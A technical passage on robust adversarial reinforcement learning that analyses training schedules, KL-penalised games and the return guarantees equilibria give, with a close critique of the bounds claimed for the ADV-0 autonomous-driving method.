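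Training can also fail from a good starting point if each player trains for too long. At K = −6.6 the amplification is 0.95, and the adversary's training converges to L = −2.56. Zhang and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the ego player, which moved steadily into the unstable region, even with tiny steps.

This follows from the cost formula. With L fixed at −2.56, the penalty term is 13.6s² and the cost per step is (K² − 12.6)s². This is negative when K lies between −3.55 and 0, so the ego player gains by letting the state grow. A larger state makes the frozen adversary push harder, which increases the penalty subtracted from the ego player's cost. The total cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

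Zhang and colleagues use a different schedule, which trains the adversary all the way to its best response after every small step of the ego player. They prove that if the amplification starts below 1, it stays below 1 and K converges to the saddle point, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N ego steps. To find such a start, they first adjust K to reduce the amplification directly. After they did this from K = −4.6, even single alternating steps converged. Some schedules with several adversary steps per ego step still failed from good starting points, so adding a few adversary steps does not always help.

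### Solving for the adversary first

The same schedule works in the merging game with a KL penalty at τ = 2. If both players instead train to a full best response, they cycle, because the adversary's best response to Go makes Yield better and its best response to Yield makes Go better. The penalty introduces this cycle, since the same procedure reached the saddle point without it.

If the ego car changes its probability of going in small steps, and the other car finds its best response after each one, the ego policy settles at the saddle point, where it goes 30% of the time. Below 30%, the other car cuts in less than half the time, so Go has the higher expected reward and its probability rises. Above 30%, the other car cuts in more than half the time, and the probability of Go falls. In effect, the ego policy is maximizing the soft-min, a concave function of its own probabilities that does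 not change as the adversary learns.

This schedule takes a lot of compute when each best response requires a full training run. It also exposes an untrained ego policy to a strong opponent. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. The adversary can then bias the data towards failures and may reduce the final policy's robustness. They add a constraint from control theory to keep the system stable during training.

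### Anticipating the adversary's response

A Stackelberg gradient lets the ego policy take the adversary's reaction into account without waiting for it. If θ and ψ are the weights of the ego policy and the adversary, and r(θ) is the adversary's best response, Huang and colleagues update the ego policy with the total derivative

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dr/dθ) · ∂J/∂ψ.

The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second accounts for how changing θ changes the adversary. Huang and colleagues estimate dr/dθ from second derivatives of the adversary's objective. This involves inverting a matrix, so they add a constant λ to its diagonal to make it invertible.

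In the game xy, the ego player's update becomes

x ← x + η(y − x/λ).

The new term pulls x towards 0 just as a penalty with τ = 1/λ would. Unlike a penalty, it generally doesn't move the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, because ∂J/∂ψ is zero when an unconstrained adversary is at its best response. As λ grows, the term shrinks and the method approaches ordinary policy gradients.

The full matrix has one entry for every pair of adversary weights, so a network with 100,000 weights gives 10 billion entries. Huang and colleagues mention approximations that would require fewer resources but leave them to future work. They also guarantee only local convergence. Under regularity conditions, the method finds a point that no small change in the ego policy can improve once the adversary has responded.

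### Keeping old opponents

Cycling depends on the ego policy forgetting how to handle earlier opponents. To prevent this, So and colleagues have the adversary search for the parameter that is worst for the current policy, such as a combination of weather and starting speed, and keep every parameter it finds in a "rehearsal buffer". The ego policy trains on random draws from the whole buffer, so each new parameter changes the training data less than the one before. On the game xy, this method brought the last policy to the saddle point. On a small test problem, removing the buffer made training unstable.

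The adversaries in Vinitsky and colleagues' populations, by contrast, all keep changing, so the players can still cycle.

The double oracle algorithm keeps old policies for both players. It starts with one policy each and repeats these steps:

1. Measure the return for every pairing of saved policies.
2. Find the equilibrium of this small table, which tells each player how often to use each saved policy.
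3. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture for each player, and add it to that player's list.
4. Stop when neither best response improves on the mixture.

Suppose both players of matching pennies start with only heads on their lists. The adversary's best response is tails, so it adds tails to its list. The ego player still has only heads, so the adversary now always plays tails, and the ego player adds tails in response. The table then contains the whole game, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability at its equilibrium, and the algorithm stops. Alternating best responses would have cycled because each player discards heads whenever it learns tails.

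Liang and colleagues use a version of this algorithm, Policy Space Response Oracles, in which reinforcement learning trains each best response. They state that it converges to an approximate equilibrium in games with a finite horizon and a fixed number of discrete actions. In the worst case it has to add every deterministic policy, and a game with 100 states and two actions has about 10³⁰ such policies. Their experiments use simulated robots with continuous actions, which the result does not cover. The algorithm returns a mixture of policies, so its guarantee requires keeping the saved networks and drawing one for each episode.

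### Steadier value estimates

Noisy estimates of the return also destabilise training. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return after each action, and the policy learns from those predictions. The predictions go out of date whenever the adversary changes.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, give each player several critics and combine their predictions as

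Q = mean + β · (standard deviation).

β starts at 1 and decays exponentially to nearly 0. Early in training, each player therefore favours actions on which its critics disagree, and later it relies on their average. To measure stability, Wu and colleagues recorded how far performance fell between consecutive evaluations. On a pole-balancing task the average fall was 17%, compared with 36% for QARL, the curriculum method of Reddi and colleagues, although QARL's result varied widely between seeds. On a two-legged walker the falls were 1.7% and 4.5%. On a simulated cheetah, four of the five comparison methods were steadier than UACER.

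Wu and colleagues prove that the combined prediction approaches the true value if every critic is right on average, which may not hold for critics trained against a changing opponent. The proof also treats the average of a finite number of critics as exact, although their random errors cancel fully only as the number of critics grows without bound. Even a perfect critic would not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, because training with exact gradients circles in the game xy. *UACER* claims to converge to a Nash equilibrium because the methods it builds on do, but one of them, Pinto and colleagues' method, has no such guarantee.

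A related method, RACER, deals with algorithms that use two critics and trust the lower prediction. If the critics differ by 10 points, the lower one is 5 points below their average, so disagreement makes the policy's learning targets too pessimistic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, add a penalty to the critics' loss:

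(q₀ − q₁)² / ( 4(S + δ) ),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two predictions, S is their average size and δ is a small constant. They describe the penalty as approximately independent of the scale of the rewards, but doubling every reward roughly doubles the penalty and quadruples the critics' squared prediction error. The balance between the two therefore still depends on the scale.

RACER also changes the game by penalizing the adversary when the robot is close to failure, for instance when its torso is low. This avoids filling the training data with falls. But the ego player does not receive an equal bonus, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the adversary has a reason to avoid some of the states in which the robot is most vulnerable.

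### How far ADV-0's solver is from its theorem

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses a contraction argument to prove convergence for players who repeatedly solve a one-round game exactly at every state. ADV-0 instead alternates gradient updates of two networks, so the proof does not rule out the cycles described above.

The solver also departs from the theorem in three specific ways:

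- **The ego policy's reward has no KL term.** As noted earlier, this is harmless in ADV-0's own game. If the penalty recurred at every step, leaving it out would change the game, but it would also remove the incentive that destabilised Zhang and colleagues' ego player.
- **The adversary chooses from a finite set of candidates.** Even if it always picked the worst of 32, this choice would move it at most ln 32 − 31/32, or 2.5 nats, from the generator's own distribution. Any larger move has to come from training the generator.
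- **A geometric rule stands in for the return.** Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the returns from full simulation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The truly worst candidate was among the rule's top four 84% of the time.

The geometric rule makes the attacks weaker. In the full-simulation test described earlier, the ego policy's return was 29.9 against the attacks the rule chose, instead of 27.6. The rule achieved about 85% of the possible reduction in return relative to random candidates.

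The adversary was therefore at least 2.3 points short of a best response, and a return measured against it overstates the ego policy's worst-case return by at least that much. The true shortfall may be larger, because full simulation was also limited to the generator's 32 proposals. A better test would freeze the ego policy and train a new adversary against it, as Reddi and colleagues did for QARL. This still gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the new adversary may not reach a best response either.

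## What the equilibrium value guarantees

Suppose that training has reached a saddle point (π\*, G\*) of a game without a penalty, and let v\* = J(π\*, G\*). The right half of the saddle-point inequality is

J(π\*, G) ≥ v\* for every adversary G in the adversary's set.

The guarantee covers wind, friction and ordinary drivers as well as hostile ones, provided that they behave like some member of the set. If conditions change from one episode to the next, the average return is still at least v\*, because it is an average of values that are each at least v\*. The guarantee does not cover behaviour outside the set. In the merging game without a penalty, Yield guarantees a return of 4 at any rate of cut-ins, but the ego car gets 0 if another car rams it.

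The guarantee applies to the expected return, not to each episode. A policy can satisfy it and still crash in some episodes if its returns in the others are high enough.

### The guarantee with a KL penalty

With a penalty, the same half of the inequality applies to the regularised objective, so J_τ(π\*, G) ≥ v\*, where v\* is now the regularised value. Writing out J_τ gives

J(π\*, G) + τ · KL(G ‖ G_ref) ≥ v\*,

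and therefore

J(π\*, G) ≥ v\* − τ · KL(G ‖ G_ref).

The guaranteed return falls by τ for each nat of divergence between the actual conditions G and the reference. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, unless G allows something that the reference rules out. In that case the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

In the merging game at τ = 2, v\* is 6.02 and the equilibrium policy goes 30% of the time. The table compares the bound with what that policy actually earns:

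| Cut-ins | KL from ordinary traffic | Guaranteed return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 5.81 | 7.20 |
| 10% (ordinary traffic) | 0 | 6.02 | 6.76 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 5.71 | 5.88 |
| 50% (equilibrium adversary) | 0.51 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 1.42 | 2.80 |

The bound is exact at the equilibrium adversary and loose everywhere else. When the adversary chooses once per episode, the formula for the Gibbs adversary gives the size of the gap:

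actual return − guaranteed return = τ · KL(G ‖ G\*).

In the first row, nobody ever cuts in and the ego car does better than in ordinary traffic, but the guarantee still drops because the divergence counts every departure from the reference, including harmless ones.

The regularised value v\* of 6.02 is the sum of the ego policy's return against the equilibrium adversary, 5.00, and the adversary's KL penalty, 1.02. The bound guarantees a return of 6.02 only in ordinary traffic, where the KL term is zero, so v\* is not a worst-case return.

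An entropy bonus for the ego policy inflates the value in the same way. In the merging game with entropy for both players at temperature 2, the value is 3.90, but the ego policy earns only 3.22 if the other car always cuts in. To get a valid guarantee, we have to subtract the ego policy's own bonus of 0.99, which leaves 2.91.

### Adding up the divergence over time

If the adversary pays the penalty at every step, the KL term in the bound must be the same discounted sum as in the game:

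J(π\*, G) ≥ v\* − τ · E[ KL₀ + γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + … ],

where KLₜ is the divergence at the state reached at step *t*, and the expectation is over the states that π\* and G reach together. For example, repeat the merging game forever with γ = 0.9 and let the other car cut in 30% of the time. Each round contributes 0.15 nats before discounting, which adds up to 1.54. The bound is then 60.2 − 3.1 = 57.1, and the actual return is 58.8. Subtracting the penalty for a single round would give 59.9, which is more than the policy earns.

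The adversary in ADV-0's game commits to a whole trajectory, so the relevant divergence is between distributions over trajectories, averaged over scenes. Small differences add up here too, so drivers who depart from the traffic model by 0.05 nats at each of 90 steps are 4.5 nats from it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* remarks that performance at the equilibrium can be related to performance under other distributions near the traffic model. The KL bound is one such relation for an exact equilibrium of ADV-0's game.

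### How the temperature changes the guarantee

A single behaviour *b* lies ln(1/G_ref(b)) nats from the reference, so the guaranteed return against it is v\* − τ ln(1/G_ref(b)). At τ = 2 this bound is negative for any behaviour that ordinary drivers show less than 4.9% of the time. It is then uninformative, because returns in the merging game are never negative.

A lower temperature extends the guarantee to rarer behaviour. At τ = 0.5 the equilibrium policy always yields and v\* is 5.07. The bound stays above zero for behaviours as rare as one in 26,000, and the guarantee against a car that always cuts in rises from 1.42 to 3.92. But in ordinary traffic the guarantee falls from 6.02 to 5.07, and the actual return falls from 6.76 to 5.80.

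The bound also gives a guarantee when the adversary faces a hard limit instead of a penalty. Against any adversary within δ nats of the reference, π\* earns at least v\* − τδ. At τ = 2 and δ = 0.51, this is 5.00. No ego policy can guarantee more at that limit, because G\* is within it and no policy earns more than 5.00 against G\*. An equilibrium policy of the penalised game is therefore also optimal under a hard limit equal to its equilibrium adversary's distance from the reference. Under other limits, its guarantee may be below the best possible.

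### Earlier versions in control theory and economics

Control theorists had bounds of this kind long before anyone trained neural adversaries. A risk-sensitive controller minimises the average of the exponential of its cost, which gives large costs extra weight. With returns in place of costs, this amounts to maximising the soft-min. *Robustness and risk-sensitive filtering*, by Boel, James and Petersen, bounds the error in the related problem of estimating a hidden state when the probability model may be wrong. The bound is the sum of a term that would apply if the model were right and a term that measures the distance between the true model and the assumed one. The KL bound has the same two terms, but the distance term is subtracted because the bound concerns returns.

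*Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control* (Dupuis, James and Petersen, 2000) derives a stochastic version of the small-gain theorem from the same criterion. Pinto and colleagues' method has no counterpart to that theorem. A KL penalty partly supplies one, since it fixes how much return the ego policy can lose per nat of change. This guarantee covers only what the reference allows, a limitation that also appears in earlier work. Dupuis (2018) defines the divergence between a design model and the true model as infinite when the true model permits something that the design model excludes.

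Economists got the penalised game from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who proposed in 2001 that a decision-maker who distrusts a model should penalise alternatives by their relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. These "multiplier preferences" are now used throughout macroeconomics and finance, according to *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026). Sargent (2019) describes the coefficient, written θ instead of τ, as the decision-maker's penalty on a "malevolent alter ego" who distorts the probabilities. His measure of the distortion also discounts over time.

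Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors also studied the version with a hard limit. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains that θ can serve as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit, so both versions can produce the same observed behaviour, but they rank plans differently. In the merging game, for instance, Go and Yield tie under a limit of 0.51 nats, while Yield ranks higher under a penalty with τ = 2.

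### When training stops short of the equilibrium

Real training ends with an ego policy π̂ and an adversary Ĝ that are probably not a saddle point. Let v̂ = J_τ(π̂, Ĝ) be the regularised value of that final pair, and suppose the adversary is within ε of its best response to π̂:

J_τ(π̂, Ĝ) ≤ J_τ(π̂, G) + ε for every G.

Writing out J_τ(π̂, G) and rearranging, as before, gives

J(π̂, G) ≥ v̂ − ε − τ · KL(G ‖ G_ref).

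The guarantee falls by the full amount of the adversary's error. The ego policy's error does not appear in the bound, because the proof does not use the left half of the saddle-point inequality. A poor ego policy has a lower v̂, but the bound remains true. For example, always yielding is not an equilibrium policy at τ = 2. Its value against its own Gibbs adversary is 5.68, which guarantees it at least 1.08 if the other car always cuts in. It earns 4 in that case.

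The reverse case is dangerous. Suppose training ends with the equilibrium adversary, which cuts in 50% of the time, and an ego policy that always goes. Go and Yield do equally well against that adversary, so v̂ is still 6.02. An engineer who took ε to be zero would conclude that the policy earns at least 1.42 if the other car always cuts in, but it earns 0. The adversary's best response to Go has a value of 4.49, so ε is 1.53. Subtracting ε lowers the bound to −0.12, which is correct because 0 is above it. The error can't be detected from the return or the regularised value, since both are the same as at the true equilibrium.

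The guarantee also does not depend on the equilibrium being unique. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value and are interchangeable, so every equilibrium ego policy has the same guarantee. The gap in ADV-0's uniqueness proof therefore does not affect the guarantee. Even the value of 5.68 that ADV-0's operator produces in the merging game is a valid guarantee for the policy that always yields.

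A policy can guarantee a minimum return even in a game with no saddle point. The crosswind game has none, but by standing upright the robot earns at least −1 against every wind the adversary can produce.

### Measuring ε

A new adversary G′, trained against the frozen π̂, gives only a lower bound on ε, because the true worst case is at most J_τ(π̂, G′):

ε ≥ v̂ − J_τ(π̂, G′).

The guarantee needs an upper bound on ε, but training a new attacker gives only a lower bound. Suppose the new attacker against the policy that always goes learns to cut in 80% of the time. The regularised value falls to 4.73, which shows that ε is at least 1.30. The true figure is 1.53, but the test can't detect the remaining 0.23. If an attacker finds no weakness, the policy may be robust, or the attacker may have been trained badly.

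Exploitability has the same problem. Liu and colleagues define it as the negative of the ego policy's return against the worst attacker. They don't subtract the value of the game, so they don't need to know it, but they still need to find the worst attacker. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, they can do this by searching the whole game tree. In RoboSumo, where simulated robots wrestle, they have to train an attacker, so their figures there are only lower bounds on exploitability.

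Ordinary sampling can replace the attacker in one case, when a penalised adversary chooses once per episode. The value of its best response is then −τ ln E_ref[exp(−R/τ)]. The average inside the logarithm is over ordinary conditions, so we can estimate it by running the frozen ego policy in simulated ordinary traffic. If returns cannot be negative, exp(−R/τ) lies between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits how far the true average can exceed the measured one.

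For the policy that always yields, 10,000 episodes at τ = 2 would typically establish with 95% confidence that the soft-min is at least 5.30; its true value is 5.68. At τ = 0.1, they would establish a lower bound of only 0.44, when the true value is 4.23. Low temperatures give the strongest guarantees in theory, but these are the hardest to verify, because the average then depends on such small numbers that the sample cannot rule out a rare disaster.

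### Published guarantees against adversarial opponents

Two groups have published guarantees for games in which the attacker controls another agent. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that releases a game-playing program, which an attacker can study by playing against it. The paper derives the program's worst-case return from the right half of the saddle-point inequality. Its method keeps K policies for each player and repeatedly trains each one against the saved opponent that currently does best against it.

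Guo and colleagues prove that this method converges to within ε of an equilibrium, even when the value function is neither convex nor concave. They assume that the value function is smooth, the learning rate stays within certain bounds, and K is large enough for the strongest saved opponent to be a true best response. Their ε covers only the error in the estimated value function, which shrinks with more episodes. The error that weakens the guarantee comes from a weak opponent, and the third assumption sets it to zero, although K was 2 in most of their experiments.

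One of their own test problems shows what can go wrong. The first player chooses *x* to make

f(x, y) = x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³

small, and the second chooses *y* to make it large, with both numbers between −50 and 50. Guo and colleagues list (6, 0) as the equilibrium and report that PATROL finds it. At that point *f* is −108. But if *y* stays at 0 and the first player switches to *x* = −50, *f* drops to −147,500. The point is an equilibrium only with respect to small changes, and the second player's supposed guarantee of −108 is false. The first player's guarantee survives, because no choice of *y* raises *f* above −108 when *x* is 6.

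A guarantee can be correct but weak. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated game in which one humanoid tries to run past another, PATROL's first player won 24% of games against PATROL's second player. If that pair is an equilibrium, the first player is guaranteed a win rate of only 24%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound varies between games and that they cannot promise any particular win rate.

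Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee for the attacker with partial control, so it covers every policy that such an attacker could produce. They point out that a Nash equilibrium is more than the defender needs, since it also makes the attacker unexploitable. The defender only needs to minimise the ego policy's exploitability, which any equilibrium ego policy does.

The algorithm finds the attacker's best response after each small step of the ego policy. After a number of steps proportional to 1/δ², the average exploitability of all the ego policies produced during training is within δ of the lowest possible. The algorithm outputs one of those policies at random, so its output is near-optimal on average, but the last policy need not be.

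The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. It also requires a bound on the "mismatch coefficient", which compares how often play reaches each state with how often an episode starts there. If best-response play always leads to a state where no episode can start, the coefficient can be infinite and the theorem gives no finite training time.

To save computation, Liu and colleagues also analyse a version in which the attacker learns much faster than the ego policy. In their theorem for this version, the ego policy's learning rate is proportional to δ⁸ and the attacker's to δ⁴, where δ is the error. Reducing the error tenfold would therefore require the ego policy to learn 100 million times more slowly. The theorem does not cover the neural networks used in their RoboSumo experiments.

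### Regularised games as robust games

Treating the regulariser as protection against errors in the model gives a different kind of guarantee. In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) study robust Markov games, in which each player evaluates its policy under the worst rewards or transition probabilities in an uncertainty set. They assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and s-rectangular uncertainty sets.

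When rewards are uncertain, a robust game has the same equilibria as an ordinary game with a suitable regulariser. The regulariser is the largest expected loss that any reward error in the uncertainty set can cause the player. For example, if the set contains all reward errors up to a certain size, the regulariser grows in proportion to that size. Common regularisers also correspond to uncertainty sets, so an algorithm that solves one kind of game solves the other.

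With entropy or KL regularization, the uncertainty set depends on the policy. The printed formula for entropy has a sign error that lowers the reward for each action, which would turn the entropy bonus into a penalty. With the sign corrected, the worst case raises every reward, which agrees with Brekelmans and colleagues' finding about entropy bonuses.

The equivalence protects the player with the regulariser, which in the merging game with a KL penalty on the adversary is the other car. At the equilibrium for τ = 2, the corresponding reward error lowers that car's payoff for cutting in by 3.22 and raises its payoff for driving normally by 1.18. Its average loss is 1.02, which equals its KL penalty. The penalty therefore makes the adversary robust to mistakes about its own payoffs. The ego car's protection comes from the KL bound, and McMahan and colleagues' theorem adds nothing to that protection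 unless the ego policy has its own regulariser.

Even then, the added protection covers only wrong rewards. For uncertain transition probabilities, McMahan and colleagues need a regulariser that also depends on the values of the next states. If the transition probabilities may be off by up to β, the penalty is β multiplied by a measure of the size of those values and a measure of how concentrated the players' policies are. The penalty is therefore larger in states where more value could be lost, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities.

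Solving a robust game can also be much harder than solving an ordinary one. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, even when the game has a single state and its original payoffs sum to zero. Each player imagines a different worst case, so the payoffs they plan for no longer sum to zero. The difficulty disappears for uncertain rewards if the regulariser splits into one strongly convex term for each player, as entropy and KL penalties do.

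## How far the guarantee extends beyond the adversary's set

The KL guarantee covers any traffic that the reference allows, and it falls by τ for each nat of distance from the reference. Real drivers may do things that the reference rules out, roads can ice over, and sensors can fail. A second theorem about ADV-0 in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* is meant to connect the return against the adversary with the return on real roads.

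### ADV-0's generalisation bound

Let G_ψ be the trained adversary and V_max the largest value that any state can have. The theorem is

J(π, real world) ≥ J(π, G_ψ) − [ γ V_max √2 / (1 − γ) ] · √KL(G_ψ ‖ G_ref),

with the divergence averaged over scenes. Unlike the KL guarantee, it does not require an equilibrium. It applies to any ego policy and any adversary, however badly trained.

The proof has three steps.

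1. **The simulation lemma.** Imagine an episode that follows the real dynamics for *t* steps and the adversary's dynamics from then on. Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition. The return changes by γᵗ⁺¹ times the difference between the expected values of the next state under the two dynamics. Adding up these changes over all *t* gives the whole difference between the real return and the return against the adversary.
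2. **Total variation.** The total variation distance TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0.4 between traffic with 10% cut-ins and traffic with 50%. The next state depends on the other car's trajectory, so its expected value differs by at most 2 · V_max · TV. Summing over all steps with discounting gives a total of at most 2γV_max · TV / (1 − γ).
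3. **Pinsker's inequality.** This standard result bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which turns the total into the penalty in the theorem. In the merging example it gives 0.51, where the true distance is 0.4.

The paper proves a parallel bound on safety. Let J_C be the expected discounted total of a cost, such as 1 for each crash, and let C_max be the largest cost possible in one step. If the policy's cost against the adversary is at most *c*, then

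J_C(π, real world) ≤ c + [ γ C_max √2 / (1 − γ)² ] · √KL(G_ψ ‖ G_ref).

The proof is the same, with costs in place of rewards.

### The real world and the reference

The objections below do not come from a published critique, but readers can check each of them by hand.

The second step of the proof requires the distance between the adversary and the real world. The paper substitutes the distance between the adversary and the reference, assuming that a model trained on recorded traffic closely approximates real traffic. A remark after the theorem extends the result to any real-world distribution within δ nats of the reference, including rare and dangerous events.

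The guarantee need not hold outside the adversary's set, even close to it. Suppose the adversary has not moved from the reference, so the KL term is zero. In the merging game, the theorem then guarantees that a policy that always goes will earn at least 9, its average in ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in 20% of the time instead of 10%, the policy earns 8, even though that traffic is only 0.04 nats from the reference.

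The triangle inequality provides the missing term:

TV(real, G_ψ) ≤ TV(real, G_ref) + TV(G_ref, G_ψ).

The corrected bound therefore subtracts a second penalty, with the same multiplier and √KL(real ‖ G_ref) in place of √KL(G_ψ ‖ G_ref). The second penalty grows with the distance between the real world and the traffic model, and nobody knows that distance exactly.

If the real world is the reference, the theorem is correct but adds little, because the saddle-point inequality already guarantees an equilibrium policy a return of at least v\* there, with no penalty. This value is never less than the policy's return against the equilibrium adversary. We could also run the policy in the reference traffic and measure its return directly.

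In that case, the theorem gives no reason to train against an adversary either. For any fixed policy, the right-hand side is highest when the adversary equals the reference, which is ordinary traffic, because the penalty is then zero and the bound is exact.

### The size of the penalty

ADV-0 uses γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns are at most 100 and the multiplier in front of the square root is about 14,000. The penalty is below 100 only if the adversary is within about 0.00005 nats of the reference. At any greater distance, the theorem's lower bound on the return is negative, which is uninformative because no policy can earn less than zero.

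The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. If this is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is about 7,300. The drift may be a different quantity, because the paper also reports drifts of 0.11 and 0.18 for two methods that never update the generator.

ADV-0's rewards do not lie between 0 and 1, but rescaling them would not shrink the penalty relative to V_max, because the penalty is always about 140 · √KL times V_max. At a KL of 0.27 nats, that is 73 times V_max. Counting only the 90 steps of an ADV-0 episode reduces the penalty to about 1,650, but returns are at most 60.

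The penalty is so large because the proof allows for a new deviation at every step, and each deviation could eliminate all of the ego policy's future return. Some of the penalty's growth reflects actual losses when the adversary acts anew at every step. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that ends all further reward, the return falls from 100 to about 99, which is 98 times the loss from a single such chance.

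But ADV-0's adversary draws one trajectory per episode. The proof treats that trajectory as though the adversary redrew it at every step, although the part already driven reveals a good deal about the rest. We can avoid both problems by applying total variation to the return of the whole episode. If returns lie between 0 and V_max, then

J(π, G_ref) ≥ J(π, G_ψ) − V_max · TV(G_ref, G_ψ) ≥ J(π, G_ψ) − V_max · √(KL/2).

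With V_max = 100, the two penalties compare as follows:

| KL between adversary and reference | Penalty in the theorem | Penalty with one draw per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 99 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 7.1 |
| 0.27 | 7,300 | 37 |

A policy that earns 60 against an adversary 0.27 nats from the reference is thus guaranteed to earn at least 23 in the reference traffic. When the policy is at equilibrium, this shorter bound is weaker than the saddle-point guarantee. In the merging game at τ = 2, the equilibrium policy earns 5.00 against its adversary. The shorter bound subtracts 5.05 from that and so guarantees nothing in ordinary traffic, while the saddle-point inequality guarantees 6.02.

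The safety bound has the same multiplier of about 14,000 when the largest cost is 1. At 0.27 nats, it allows the expected cost to rise by as much as 7,300. If an episode ends at its first crash, the cost cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only below about five billionths of a nat.

The episode-level argument is more useful here. The probability of a crash differs between two kinds of traffic by at most their total variation distance, which is at most 0.37 when the KL divergence is 0.27 nats. A policy that crashes in 10% of episodes against the adversary therefore crashes in at most 47% of episodes in reference traffic. The saddle-point inequality does not provide this bound, because the adversary minimises the return and a policy can earn a high return despite some crashes.

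*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* presents the theorem as motivation for ADV-0's objective. It describes the training procedure as a tractable surrogate for improving the bound and states that ADV-0 does not optimise the formula itself. Training uses a linear KL penalty because that leads to the Gibbs adversary, while the square root in the bound comes from Pinsker's inequality.

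This reply is fair for the ego policy's updates, which raise the first term of the bound while the adversary stays fixed. The adversary's updates weaken the bound by making both terms worse, because the generator starts at the reference, where the penalty is zero, and moves away to lower the ego policy's return. The linear penalty limits this movement only weakly. At τ = 0.1, moving 0.27 nats incurs a penalty of 0.027 points.

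### Which unseen conditions a guarantee covers

Whether a guarantee applies depends on how the new conditions differ from those in the game. The table assumes an ego policy at equilibrium, with examples from driving:

| Unseen condition | Example | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| New opponent inside the adversary's set | A driver with a new mixture of familiar manoeuvres | v\*, or v\* − τ · KL with a penalty |
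| Familiar event at a new rate | Cut-ins rise from 10% to 30% | The same; 5.71 in the merging game at τ = 2 |
| Event that the reference rules out | A car rams the ego car | None, because the KL divergence is infinite |
| Opponent of a new kind | A driver who reacts, or two hostile cars at once | None in ADV-0's game |
| New scene | A type of junction missing from the data | None |
| Changed physics | Ice | None, unless the adversary could produce the same effect |
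| Faulty sensors | A camera that misjudges distance | None, unless the adversary controls the observations |
| Changed reward | Passengers care more about comfort | None, apart from a simple bound for small changes |

In its discussion of assumptions, the ADV-0 paper likewise restricts the guarantee to rare but plausible traffic events that the pretrained generator can model, and excludes "out-of-domain anomalies".

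An event that the reference rules out does less damage to the average return than the infinite divergence suggests, provided that it is rare. Suppose the event happens in a fraction *p* of episodes and the remaining episodes follow some distribution G that the reference allows. If returns cannot be negative, the ego policy still earns at least

(1 − p) · [ v\* − τ · KL(G ‖ G_ref) ].

If other cars ram the ego car once in a thousand episodes and otherwise drive as they normally would under the reference, the equilibrium policy at τ = 2 is guaranteed an average of 6.01 instead of 6.02. The guarantee doesn't cover the individual episodes in which the ramming happens, and those may be the ones that matter for safety.

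New scenes are outside the game because scenes come from the dataset, not from ADV-0's adversary. The equilibrium value is an average over the dataset's scenes, so a policy could satisfy the guarantee and still drive badly at one type of junction.

The guarantee covers changed physics when some adversary in the set would produce the same transitions. The forces in Pinto and colleagues' game can sometimes do this, but ADV-0's adversary only steers another car, so it cannot make the ego car's tyres lose grip.

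The simulation lemma covers changes in physics, since it applies to any two sets of dynamics. But it measures the change in total variation, which doesn't depend on how far apart two outcomes are. In a deterministic simulator, a change in friction that moves the car by a millimetre puts all the probability on a different next state, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A useful bound would need a distance that is small when outcomes are close, and an assumption that similar states have similar values.

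The saddle-point inequality guarantees a minimum return for π\*, but this guarantee does not extend to π\* with a faulty sensor, such as a camera that gives false readings. False readings make the policy choose different actions in the same true state, so it acts like a different policy. Training against an adversary that falsifies observations, like the one Nakanishi and colleagues studied, can cover sensor errors up to the largest size that adversary is allowed to cause.

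If the reward changes by at most *d* at each step, the return changes by at most d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step lowers the return by at most 1 point. Larger errors need a different kind of protection, such as a guarantee over the set of altered rewards that Brekelmans and colleagues derived from the ego policy's regulariser.

### When the adversary's set is too wide

Giving the adversary more to choose from, as the table might seem to recommend, can produce a policy that is too timid to be useful. In the extreme case of a snowstorm that defeats every policy, So and colleagues point out, the car may as well do nothing, and training on that storm alone teaches it nothing about driving in good weather.

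A set can cause excessive caution even if it contains no hopeless situation. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give this example of two policies in two environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 0 | 0 |
| **Policy B** | 100 | −1 |

Maximising the worst-case return selects policy A, which gives up 100 points in one environment to save a single point in the other.

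Dennis and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, defined as J\*(θ) − J(π, θ), where J\*(θ) is the best possible return in environment θ. Policy A has a regret of 100 in environment 1, while policy B's regret is never more than 1, so this rule selects B. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in decision theory in 1951 as an alternative to Abraham Wald's rule of maximising the worst-case payoff.

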